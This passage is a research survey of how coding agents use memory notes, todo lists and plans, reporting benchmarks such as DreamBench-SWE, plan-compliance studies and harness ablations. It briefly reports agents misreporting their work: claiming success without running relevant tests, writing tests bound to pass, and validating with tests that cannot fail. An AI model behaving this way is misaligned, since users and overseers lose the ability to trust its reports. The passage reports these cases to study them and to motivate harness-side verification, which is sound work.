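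A correct note can also go out of date. Dolezal (2026), in *Episodic memory for coding agents*, imagines an agent that learns to start the tests with `make test-int` because this also starts the database they need. The agent saves the command in a one-line note. A month later the command fails, and the user wants to know what it was for. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default, so the explanation may be gone. Dolezal recommends linking each lesson to its source. An entry in an ExecPlan's Decision Log partly does this if it includes the reason.

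The problem is hard to avoid because an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains. In the remedy Anthropic calls dreaming, the model rereads the logs of earlier sessions and corrects its notes while no user is waiting.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on this research, describes Claude recording the wrong location for a building while playing Pokémon Red. Claude kept following the note, fell into the same trap repeatedly and made no progress. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the original log, found the mistake and rewrote the note, and afterwards Claude got through that part of the game. The correction was possible because the harness had kept the log. An agent that inherits only a progress file can check it only against the project itself.

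Keeping more notes does not solve the problem. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps. Many soon went out of date, and the model later spent much of its effort searching through them.

A correct, current note is useless if the agent doesn't see it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that saved a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but loaded only six memory entries before each task. The agent saw the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available, or 26%. Anthropic's routine avoids this by having the agent read the whole progress file at the start. This works while the file is short, but reading it takes more tokens as the log grows.

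An agent can do worse with notes than without them. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

### Testing stale and false notes with DreamBench-SWE

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) applies this question to coding with 60 traps, each a sequence of three sessions on the same project. The harness plants evidence in the first two sessions and sets a task in the third that depends on that evidence. Hidden tests then check the agent's code.

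The traps come in five families:

- Conventions: the agent has to remember a rule of the project.
- Generated files: some files are the output of a program, so the agent has to change the source and generate them again.
- Stale architecture: the first session records which part of the project is responsible for something, and the second session moves it.
- Reviewer preferences: a reviewer gives an instruction and later narrows or changes it.
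- Flaky tests: a test fails for reasons unrelated to the code, and the agent must avoid "fixing" a fault that doesn't exist.

Many of the tasks depend on an arbitrary marker. For instance, a reviewer in session 1 might require every new function in one part of the project to include an exact code. That code isn't in the instructions or files for session 3, and the agent can't guess it, so the agent passes only if the memory preserved it.

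Singh ran the traps in July 2026 with GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each memory system faced all 60 traps three times, for 180 attempts.

| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Passes out of 180 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 12% |
| A task tracker | 19 | 11% |
| A plain summary of each session | 21 | 12% |
| Lessons written after each session | 67 | 37% |
| A word-for-word record of the planted evidence | 89 | 49% |
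| The word-for-word record plus sorted and maintained notes | 95 | 53% |

The task tracker did no better than an empty memory. This makes sense for these traps, because a record that a step is finished doesn't include the exact code that a reviewer asked for. Summaries failed too. The result supports OpenAI's rule that a plan should itself contain the necessary details. However, Singh wrote simple trackers and summaries for the benchmark, so products that do more might score higher.

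The word-for-word record had an advantage that a working agent wouldn't have, because the harness stored exactly the evidence it had planted. During the migration, nobody tells the agent that the remark about the currency test will matter in session 3 and that a hundred other observations won't.

Singh's maintained notes closely resembled dreaming. Between sessions, a model sorted the notes by type, repaired contradictions and hid outdated entries from the agent. Adding these notes to the word-for-word record produced six more passes than the record alone, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.52). With the sorted notes alone, the agent passed 80 attempts. It passed 79 when outdated notes were not hidden and 88 when contradictions were not repaired. These comparisons are too rough to show that the maintenance did harm, but they give no sign that it helped.

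Singh later repeated the test with four of the set-ups. The agent passed 21 attempts with no memory, 82 with the word-for-word record and 83 with the combined system. It passed 97 with Mem0, a commercial memory service, set to store text exactly as received. In the first run, the agent had passed 20 with a Mem0 set-up of the same label, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the product.

Automatic checks flagged the use of stale notes in 756 of 3,780 cases (20%). They also found that agents repeated an earlier error in 1,512 of the 2,646 cases where they could have avoided it (57%). Singh treats these rates as diagnostic and bases the main comparisons on the hidden tests.

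The benchmark measures the harm from lost notes better than the harm from false ones. It included two small groups of traps in which the agent was supposed to hold back, for example because the evidence was insufficient. The agent with no memory passed all 18 attempts in these groups, so they could not show whether memory makes an agent more careful. It passed three of the other 162 attempts. A separate measure of harmful notes was zero for every system, so it could not distinguish between them.

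The agents could edit files but not run the project's Python tests. An agent that could run them might have discovered that some of its notes were wrong.

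## Do agents do what their plans say?

An agent can have a correct, current plan in its context and still do something else. In the migration, the plan might start with the two helper files and end with a full test run, but the harness normally lets the agent start with the invoice page or stop without running any tests. Notes that list unfinished work as done are a separate problem. Even an accurate plan may be a poor guide to what the agent will do next, and this matters when a user approves the plan and then leaves the agent alone.

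Two groups of researchers measured how often agents depart from their plans. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) gave agents a plan and checked whether they followed it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, 2026) had models write their own plans and compared the models' actions with those plans.

### A plan that comes with the task

Liu and colleagues used SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing bugs in software projects. Its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before its task, contains a plan with four phases:

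- Navigate: find and read the files that the bug report concerns.
- Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
- Validate: run that test again and write further tests of the fix.

Someone else writes this plan and SWE-agent doesn't enforce it, so the experiment shows how closely a model follows a workflow it was given. This is only indirect evidence about how far models follow todo lists they write themselves.

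Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from real Python projects, with tests that check whether the agent's change works. According to the research group Epoch AI, an engineer could fix most of the problems in under an hour. Epoch AI also rates the risk of contamination as high, meaning models may have seen the solutions during training. Liu and colleagues left out the three hardest problems, which none of their models solved under any plan.

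The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small under eight settings each, for a total of 21,120 runs.

| Setting | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
| No plan | Only the request to fix the problem |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
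| Added test runs | The standard plan, with a run of the project's existing tests before and after it |
| Added summary | The standard plan, then a summary of the changes |
| New order | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

### Scoring a run against the plan

A program sorted every action into a phase. For example, reading a file counted as navigation, and writing a new test counted as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running the project's existing tests had its own label because the standard plan doesn't mention them. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

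Liu and colleagues then calculated three measures of plan compliance, each with a maximum of 1:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once in the run.
- Order compliance looks at when each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases that occur in the plan's order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run taken together. It falls when the agent does a kind of work that the plan doesn't include.

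The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one example, the plan was to read the code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The agent spent steps 1 to 4 on a test to reproduce the bug, started reading the code at step 5, first tried a patch at step 8 and first validated it at step 10. In the plan's order, the phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list is 1, 8, 10, so three of the four phases were in order and order compliance is 0.75. The agent covered every phase and did nothing outside the plan, so the other two measures are 1. The overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

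In another run, the agent read some code, patched it and submitted the result. It covered two of the four phases, in the right order, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5. Phase fidelity is 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63. The agent didn't fix its bug in either this run or the previous one.

Skipping a phase lowers the overall score more (to 0.83) than doing one in the wrong place (to 0.91), because a skipped phase lowers two measures. Returning to a phase does not lower the score. An agent that validates its patch, finds a case it missed, then patches and validates again can still score 1. Extra work does lower the score, even when it is sensible. For example, an agent that follows the standard plan perfectly and also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.93.

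The measures also don't reflect how well the agent did each phase. A test that could never fail counts as validation just as much as a thorough one.

### Habits from training

Under the standard plan, the four models behaved differently. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also did work outside the plan, mostly running existing tests. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easy problems. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, but often omitted phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

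The results without a plan help to explain these differences. Most of Devstral-small's runs still went through all four phases. GPT-5 mini followed the same workflow but often skipped reproduction, while the two DeepSeek models mostly read some code and patched it. Liu and colleagues conclude that each model falls back on a workflow it learned in training. If so, some of the apparent compliance with the standard plan comes from training rather than from the plan, since Devstral-small would have done much the same without it.

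All four models still solved fewer problems without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose usual behavior already resembled the plan. It was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely. A model may therefore benefit from a plan that it doesn't fully carry out.

However, the plan also led to some failures. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23 problems only when it had no plan, DeepSeek-R1 solved 11, Devstral-small 28 and GPT-5 mini 34. Much of this is chance. Across three runs with the standard plan, between 19% and 42% of the problems, depending on the model, had different outcomes. Among problems with consistent outcomes, the numbers fell to 4, 7, 16 and 4 respectively.

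In the remaining cases, the agent with a plan followed it and wrote a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may have seen the solution in training. If so, these cases are poor evidence for skipping tests on new code.

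### When the plan leaves something out

Removing one phase from the plan could do more harm than removing the whole plan. When the plan left out the reproduction phase but kept the other three, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently than with no plan, and they solved notably fewer problems than with the standard plan. They seem to have treated the list as complete and skipped reproduction more often because it wasn't listed.

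GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it relies on that phase to find and fix bad patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation when it has no plan, did only slightly worse.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret. When the plan lacked the reproduction step, the model produced badly formed tool calls on 349 of the 497 problems, and SWE-agent eventually ended those runs. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the researchers only added a summary step to the end of the plan. A summary step can hardly make a bug harder to fix, so most of these failures probably have little to do with the quality of the plan. The other models provide better evidence that a bad plan is worse than none.

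Adding sensible steps to the plan did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan included running the existing tests first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long test output shifted its attention from the bug to the test environment. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran those tests by default, and their results hardly changed.

When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, DeepSeek-V3 often followed that order. It solved 196 problems, compared with 191 under the standard plan, a difference that could easily be chance. Devstral-small kept writing the test first and solved moderately fewer problems than under the standard plan.

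The most consistent improvement came from repeating the standard plan every five steps, much as early versions of Claude Code repeated the goal. With these reminders, all four models solved more problems and departed from the plan less often. The reminders contained no new information about the bug, so some of the earlier departures must have come from losing track of the plan. Reminders sometimes brought agents back from side tasks such as exploring unrelated folders.

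### Does following the plan lead to success?

Agents usually followed the plan more closely in runs that solved the problem, but the differences were often small. The table shows overall compliance when agents received reminders.

| Model | Runs that solved the problem | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

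GPT-5 mini is the exception, as its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones. The same was true under the standard plan, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.285). Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to problem difficulty. On easy problems, where the bug report already points to the faulty code, GPT-5 mini goes straight to the patch and usually succeeds, but on hard problems it follows the plan more closely and fails more often.

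DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gap in compliance between solved and unsolved runs, but a run that breaks off early cannot reach the later phases, so the failure may have caused the low compliance score. Under the standard plan, solved runs complied significantly more than unsolved runs for DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) and Devstral-small (p = 0.00001), but not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). The experiments that changed the prompt are better evidence that plans affect success, because the researchers chose the agent's plan independently of the problem's difficulty.

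To check whether familiarity with the problems explained the results, Liu and colleagues also used SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to overlap less with training data. The models solved so few of its 266 Python problems that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort on reading and patching the code and often never reached validation. Because the problems are both harder and less familiar, it isn't clear which difference lowered compliance.

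### Plans that models write for themselves

Oota and colleagues come closer to the case of an agent that draws up its own todo list. Before each task, the model chose one of four kinds of plan and wrote the plan out:

- Predefined: a fixed list that the agent commits to before it starts.
- Sequential: a list that the agent may revise after each step.
- Hierarchical: subgoals, each with steps of its own.
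- Search: several competing plans, from which the agent picks one.

The harness placed the plan in the model's context and ran an ordinary agent loop, where the model could ignore the plan. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. The plan counted as followed only if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the declared order, though it could take other actions in between.

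The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the plan survived, first for all runs and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All runs | 1–3 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
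|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | Gemma 4 | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
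| | Gemma 4 | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 | 25 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 | 33 |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues report that the plan survived in 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Their detailed results for the same three go as low as 12%. On the coding tasks alone, the range was 12% to 25%.

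Longer plans survived less often, partly because each added step is another chance for the plan to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 wrote plans of 4.6 steps on average, and 25% survived. If every step had the same independent chance of happening in its place, that chance would be about 74%, and only about 5% of ten-step plans would survive. A low survival rate for long plans therefore doesn't mean that the agent ignored most of their steps.

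Some of these departures were allowed. Sequential planning explicitly lets the agent revise its remaining steps, but the program compared its actions with the original list. Predefined plans are a fairer test because the agent commits to a fixed list. Even then, on SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 followed only 30% of its plans and Qwen3.6 only 28%, compared with 23% and 21% for sequential plans.

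Some agents may have run out of steps before they reached the end of the list, because they had at most 24 for each task.

The matching program is not very reliable either. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34), so it was about as reliable as a person, but people often disagreed about whether an agent had followed its plan. The researchers did not repeat this check on the coding tasks, so the percentages there are rough.

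### Making the harness carry out the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate harness for each kind of plan. Each harness enforced the plan's declared structure by controlling the order of work. For a predefined plan, it gave the model one step at a time. For a hierarchical plan, a coordinating agent handed out subgoals to other agents.

The table compares success on SWE-bench Verified when the plan was only in the context, when the harness enforced the kind of plan the model had chosen, and when the harness used the most successful kind for every task.

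| Model | Plan only in the context | Model's own choice enforced | Best kind enforced throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

Hierarchical plans worked best for all three models on these tasks. The gains on ALFWorld were much larger. DeepSeek-V4's success rate there rose from 48% to 72% with the model's own choice enforced, and to 92% when the harness always used search.

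The abstract reports gains from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures compare a plan in the context with the best of four kinds, which the researchers could identify only after trying them all. Holding a model to its own choice produced a smaller gain, 5.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 on the coding tasks.

Some of that gain may come from doing more work. Hierarchical and search plans generally used more tokens than the ordinary loop, and with search the agent could try up to four plans before a judge chose one result. When the researchers ran the ordinary loop three times without a plan and had the same judge pick a result, DeepSeek-V4 solved 41.0% of the coding problems and Qwen3.6 solved 30.4%, almost the same as when enforcing each model's own choice. On ALFWorld, repeated runs did not close the gap with search.

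Under the harness's control, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 finished all of their sequential plans on the coding tasks, which they could revise along the way, but at most 1% of their predefined and hierarchical plans. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had nearly 14 steps on average, of which it completed two before it ran out of room. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet it solved 44% of the problems, its best result with any kind of plan. Nearly all of its successful fixes with hierarchical plans therefore came from runs that left part of the plan undone.

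The models were also poor at matching the kind of plan to the task. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times and found no reliable difference in expected success between the real and shuffled choices. The choices seem to reflect each model's general preference more than the task.

### Adaptation and drift

An agent may depart from its plan because it has learned something, or because it has lost track of what it was doing. Suppose the migration plan is to run the automatic converter on all 40 files. If the converter breaks file 12 and the agent converts that file and the rest by hand, the change is adaptation. It is drift if the agent notices the old failure in the currency test and spends an hour changing how the application rounds money, then goes back to the converter and finishes the list.

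The two studies' measures don't distinguish the agent that drifted from the agent that adapted, and one may even score the drifting agent higher. The agent that drifted would pass the check by Oota and colleagues, because extra actions between steps don't count against it, while the agent that adapted could fail because it never finished the conversion step as written. Liu and colleagues would probably label both agents' work as patching and give them the same score.

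Liu and colleagues found signs of both adaptation and drift. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems, and Devstral-small would not write its test after the patch. Both behaviours look like adaptation, while the effect of the reminders points to drift. The researchers therefore advise against training models to maximise compliance, because an agent trained that way might follow a bad plan to the end, as some did when they kept fitting their patches to a wrong test. They prefer to use compliance as a warning sign, so that a harness could remind the agent or revise the plan when a departure seems harmful. The harness would still need some way to judge which departures are harmful.

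Compliance also doesn't measure honesty. A plan is dishonest if the model writes down steps it doesn't intend to take, and neither study tested what the models intended. An agent can depart from its plan openly, for example by planning to store dates as text, discovering that two files sort by date, and telling the user it has switched to numbers. Another agent would score 1 if it went through all four phases in order, even if it validated its patch with a test that cannot fail and then reported that everything works.

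A reader needs to know why an agent departed from its plan to judge the change. A decision log can provide the reason if the agent records it when it makes the change.

### Predicting an agent from its plan

Agents are more likely to carry out some steps of a plan than others. In the study by Liu and colleagues, agents consistently read and edited code, whether or not the plan told them to. Three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test, and the DeepSeek models often skipped validation too when they had no plan. A user who reads the migration plan can therefore be fairly confident that the agent will convert files, but less confident that it will run the full test suite, which would reveal mistakes in the other steps.

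The user can have the harness run the tests before it accepts the work, so that they run whatever the model does. Shorter plans also help, because on SWE-bench Verified the models followed 33% to 48% of plans with up to three steps, but only 4% to 16% of those with six or seven. Approving the helper files first and the remaining 38 files later lets the user predict what the agent will do more reliably than approving everything at once.

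Oota and colleagues had another model grade plans for the ALFWorld tasks, and the grades had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (the strongest correlation was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match). DeepSeek-V4 received better grades for its sequential plans than for its search plans, but it solved 64% of tasks with sequential plans and 91% with search plans. The grades measured whether a plan looked like a good strategy before the work began, which is also all that a user can judge when approving one.

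These percentages may not hold for the agents that people use most. Liu and colleagues tested a small version of GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 or earlier. Oota and colleagues tested newer but mid-sized models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. A stronger model might follow its plans more closely, as Anthropic found when reminders led Claude to treat its list as binding. Or it might depart from them more often because it notices more problems along the way.

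Both studies also compared the agent's actions with a fixed plan, but an agent with a todo tool can rewrite its list as it works. If the migration agent replaces "run the converter" with "convert by hand" and then does so, its actions match the current plan but not the one the user approved. A study of todo tools would have to compare each action with the list at that moment, and separately check whether the user learned of any changes.

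## Do written plans and notes make agents more successful?

All four models that Liu and colleagues tested solved fewer problems without a plan in their instructions. But SWE-agent's developers wrote that plan, and it was the same for every bug. A todo list that the agent writes itself, or notes from an earlier session, might help more or less than this fixed plan.

Researchers have made three kinds of comparison that bear on this, and it is easy to run them together. For the migration, they would look like this:

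- A plan against no plan: the same agent does the migration twice, with and without a todo tool.
- Notes against no notes: an agent converts the last 18 files with or without the progress file from earlier sessions.
- One harness against another: the same model does the migration in Claude Code and in a simpler harness.

Comparisons of whole harnesses are the most common and the hardest to interpret. Claude Code has had a todo tool, but it also has its own editing tools, instructions and way of handling long sessions. Any of these could explain a better result.

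### What makes one harness better than another?

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent solved 43.6% of 731 problems from SWE-bench Pro, while the harness in *Confucius Code Agent* (2025), which compacts its context and can take notes, solved 52.7%. A smaller test on 100 problems suggests that this gap came mostly from better tools for editing files and running commands rather than from written memory. The better tools raised the success rate from 44.0% to 51.0%, and context management then added only 0.6 points. Context management helped the older Claude Sonnet 4 more, raising its success rate from 42.0% to 48.6%.

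In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a harness more systematically. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model works through the command line, and added one component at a time. They measured the results on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent must rebuild an entire program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The table shows how the main additions changed the score.

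| Added to the minimal harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Todo list | Small gain | Small gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Claude Code scored 52.33 and 52.76 with the two models, only one or two points above the combined version. A few simple parts can therefore provide most of Claude Code's advantage over the minimal harness, and the todo list contributed little.

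The todo list closely resembled TodoWrite. It held up to ten items, with at most one in progress, and the harness reminded the model when it had not updated the list for several rounds. The gain was small, even though Hu and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which should have made a written list more useful because the model had fewer other places to work out its steps.

### Removing the todo tool

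Only two published studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have removed a todo tool from a coding agent while leaving the rest of the harness unchanged. Hu and colleagues published one in September 2026, and Fan, Zhang and colleagues published the other, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the same month.

Fan and colleagues built their own harness with a tool called `update_plan`. The harness prompts the model for a plan before its first action and adds the current plan to the model's input at every later turn, without keeping old copies. This keeps the plan always in view, as Ji intended by rewriting todo.md. For comparison, the researchers removed the tool, its instructions, the reminders and the plan itself. Both settings kept a general instruction to explore the project, make the change and run suitable tests, so the comparison measures the effect of the list rather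 than the workflow.

The models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one model from Mistral. The table shows results on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Solved with list | Solved without | Cost with list | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 |
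| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 |

Only the smallest model's gain is statistically significant. The others solved slightly fewer problems with the list, but each setting had one run per problem, so those differences could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the smallest model again did better with the list (13.5% against 9.0%), the 120B model did equally well with and without it, and the other two did slightly worse. None of those differences was significant.

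The smallest model gained because the list kept it from ending its runs early. Without a list, half of its runs on SWE-bench Verified ended within about five turns, and 69% ended before it had changed any code. With the list, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 28% ended without a change. The list may have improved the model's persistence more than its planning. In the migration, an agent with the list would go on to convert some files instead of stopping after reading a few.

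For the two strongest models, the list made runs shorter instead of longer. The median fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the missing turns were checks after the model had edited the code. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant because success hardly changed. That is probably right for most problems, but both models solved slightly fewer problems, and a single run isn't enough to tell whether a few of the missing checks would have caught a mistake.

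In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues tested two related tools for coding agents, one for recording a hypothesis and its status and the other a scratchpad for free-form reasoning. Neither changed the agents' behaviour much. The models mostly used the tools to write down reasoning they would have done anyway. A todo tool could have the same weakness, since it stores what the model writes and adds no information about the project.

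### When does a list save money?

Developers also care about the todo tool because it takes time and tokens to use. *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (Ishikawa, 2026) contains the only published measurement of Claude Code with and without its todo tools.

| | With todo tools | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 5 | −29% |
| Output tokens | 2,286 | 1,373 | −40% |
| Cost | $0.405 | $0.323 | −20% |

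Removing ten calls that created and updated tasks saved $0.082, or 20% of the original $0.405. Ishikawa gives the saving as about 25%, which is its share of the new, lower cost.

This is a single task, and Ishikawa doesn't describe it or compare the quality of the two results. Ishikawa's company also resells Anthropic's products. The figures are a reasonable example of the overhead on a short job, but they can't show what happens on a long one.

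Fan and colleagues found that the list cut costs by about 30% for the largest Nemotron and 32% for Mistral on SWE-bench Verified. Both results could be right. Their agents typically worked for 50 to 100 turns, so a list that helped an agent stop earlier could save much more than it cost. On a seven-turn task, an agent has few unnecessary turns to cut, and ten bookkeeping calls are a large part of the work.

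But a todo list doesn't always shorten long tasks. On ProgramBench, where runs lasted more than 100 steps, a list reduced the number of steps by less than 2%. With the list, Qwen3.7-Max read 21% more tokens and wrote 40% more, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's token use rose by 4% or less. Hu and colleagues' agents had to build whole programs, so they may still have had useful work to do when an agent fixing a single bug would have been ready to stop.

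### Do notes help?

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult questions that agents answer by searching for information, when it could keep notes. It answered 60.4% of the questions correctly without a memory folder and 67.2% with one. The folder let the model write information to files and read it later.

This result concerns search, not coding. A search agent that loses track of its earlier findings may be able to recover them only from its notes. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in the project itself, so notes add less.

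*Confucius Code Agent* includes a test of notes in coding. A coding agent worked on problems from SWE-bench Pro, and a separate agent took notes on what the coding agent had learned, including errors and approaches that failed. The coding agent then retried the 151 problems that had notes, with the notes available.

The success rate rose from 53.0% to 54.4%, or about two more problems. The average number of turns fell from 64 to 61, and token use fell from 104,000 to 93,000. That is a small benefit for nearly ideal conditions, since the notes were about the same problems and an agent's notes are usually about a different task from the one it faces next. The gain of two problems could easily be chance, because the researchers didn't run the problems a second time without notes, and Liu and colleagues found that at least 19% of problems had different outcomes when they repeated a run. The drop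 in tokens is somewhat better evidence that the agent avoided repeating work.

Other designs have produced larger gains. Singh cites work by Shen and colleagues, who stored past experience by subtask, such as finding the faulty code or testing a fix, so that an agent could look up what was relevant to its current step. With this memory, four models solved an average of 4.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified. Singh's own benchmark showed a much larger effect, but its tasks were designed so that an agent could hardly pass without remembering a particular detail. The benefit on ordinary work depends on how often such details come up.

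Agents also have to use what the harness has saved. In one setup that Fan and colleagues tested, the harness removed old tool results from the context but kept full copies, which the agent could call a tool to read again. The agents rarely did, and in 36 of 64 settings with this tool they never called it. Agents with the tool did better in 15 of 32 matched comparisons, worse in 14 and equally well in three. An agent may not call the tool because it doesn't know what it has lost, or because opening the original file again is easier.

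When the context window is small, compaction can let an agent finish a task it would otherwise fail. In Fan and colleagues' study, with a window of 32,000 tokens, agents that shortened their context in some way solved 35.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than agents that did not. With 128,000 tokens, the gap was 2.7 points. Without compaction, a run ended when it ran out of space, so the main benefit was being able to continue.

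Compaction lowered the models' scores by four to five points in Hu and colleagues' tests, though it cut the number of tokens the models read by 54% and 77%. The agents lost details of the requirements and of what they had already built, which they needed later. A written plan might reduce this loss. The version with all components, including compaction and the todo list, scored well above the minimal harness. But it also had better tools and subagents, so its score doesn't show whether the list made up for the lost details.

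*Harness-of-Harness* (2026) gives some evidence that plans help across several rounds of work. The system had Codex with GPT-5.5 build 45 games over three rounds each. The average score was 71.52 out of 100 with the full system and 63.39 without updating the plan between rounds. Both versions had a plan, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do without one. The score also fell to 65.23 without feedback between rounds and to 63.67 without the head start from earlier work. The plan may therefore be valuable mainly as a way to use what the agent learned in the previous round.

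### Combining a plan with a memory

If that is how plans help, a plan and a record of past attempts should help more together than separately. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested this with a system called PMCoder in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*.

PMCoder's harness, rather than the model, keeps track of the plan. The model first divides the bug report into subtasks and assigns each one to a phase: exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification. Simple rules in the harness then determine which phase the agent is in, based on its last command and the reasoning it wrote. The harness also determines when a subtask is finished. Zhang and colleagues did not want to rely on the model's own account, because in some trial runs the agent had printed a success message without running a relevant test, or had written a test that was bound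 to pass.

The memory stores every message and tool result from the run, along with the files each command touched. As the agent works, the harness selects items that are relevant to the current subtask but don't repeat each other. It scores each item *v* with this formula:

score(*v*) = 0.7 × relevance(*v*) − 0.3 × (highest similarity between *v* and any item already selected)

Relevance depends on the words an item shares with the current subtask and on how closely its files are connected to the files in use. Suppose the migration agent is fixing the date sorting, and the harness has already selected one error message about it. A second, nearly identical message might have a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9, for a score of 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A note about where the project reads dates might have a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1, for a score of 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. The harness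 would choose the note because it adds new information.

The plan and the memory affect each other. The current phase determines how much the harness retrieves, which is more during exploration and less, but more focused, during implementation. The harness also uses the memory to detect when the agent is stuck, for example when it has edited one file six times or repeated the same action eight times. It then marks the subtask as failed and suggests restoring the damaged files and trying again. The harness adds these messages to the latest tool result, and the agent can ignore them.

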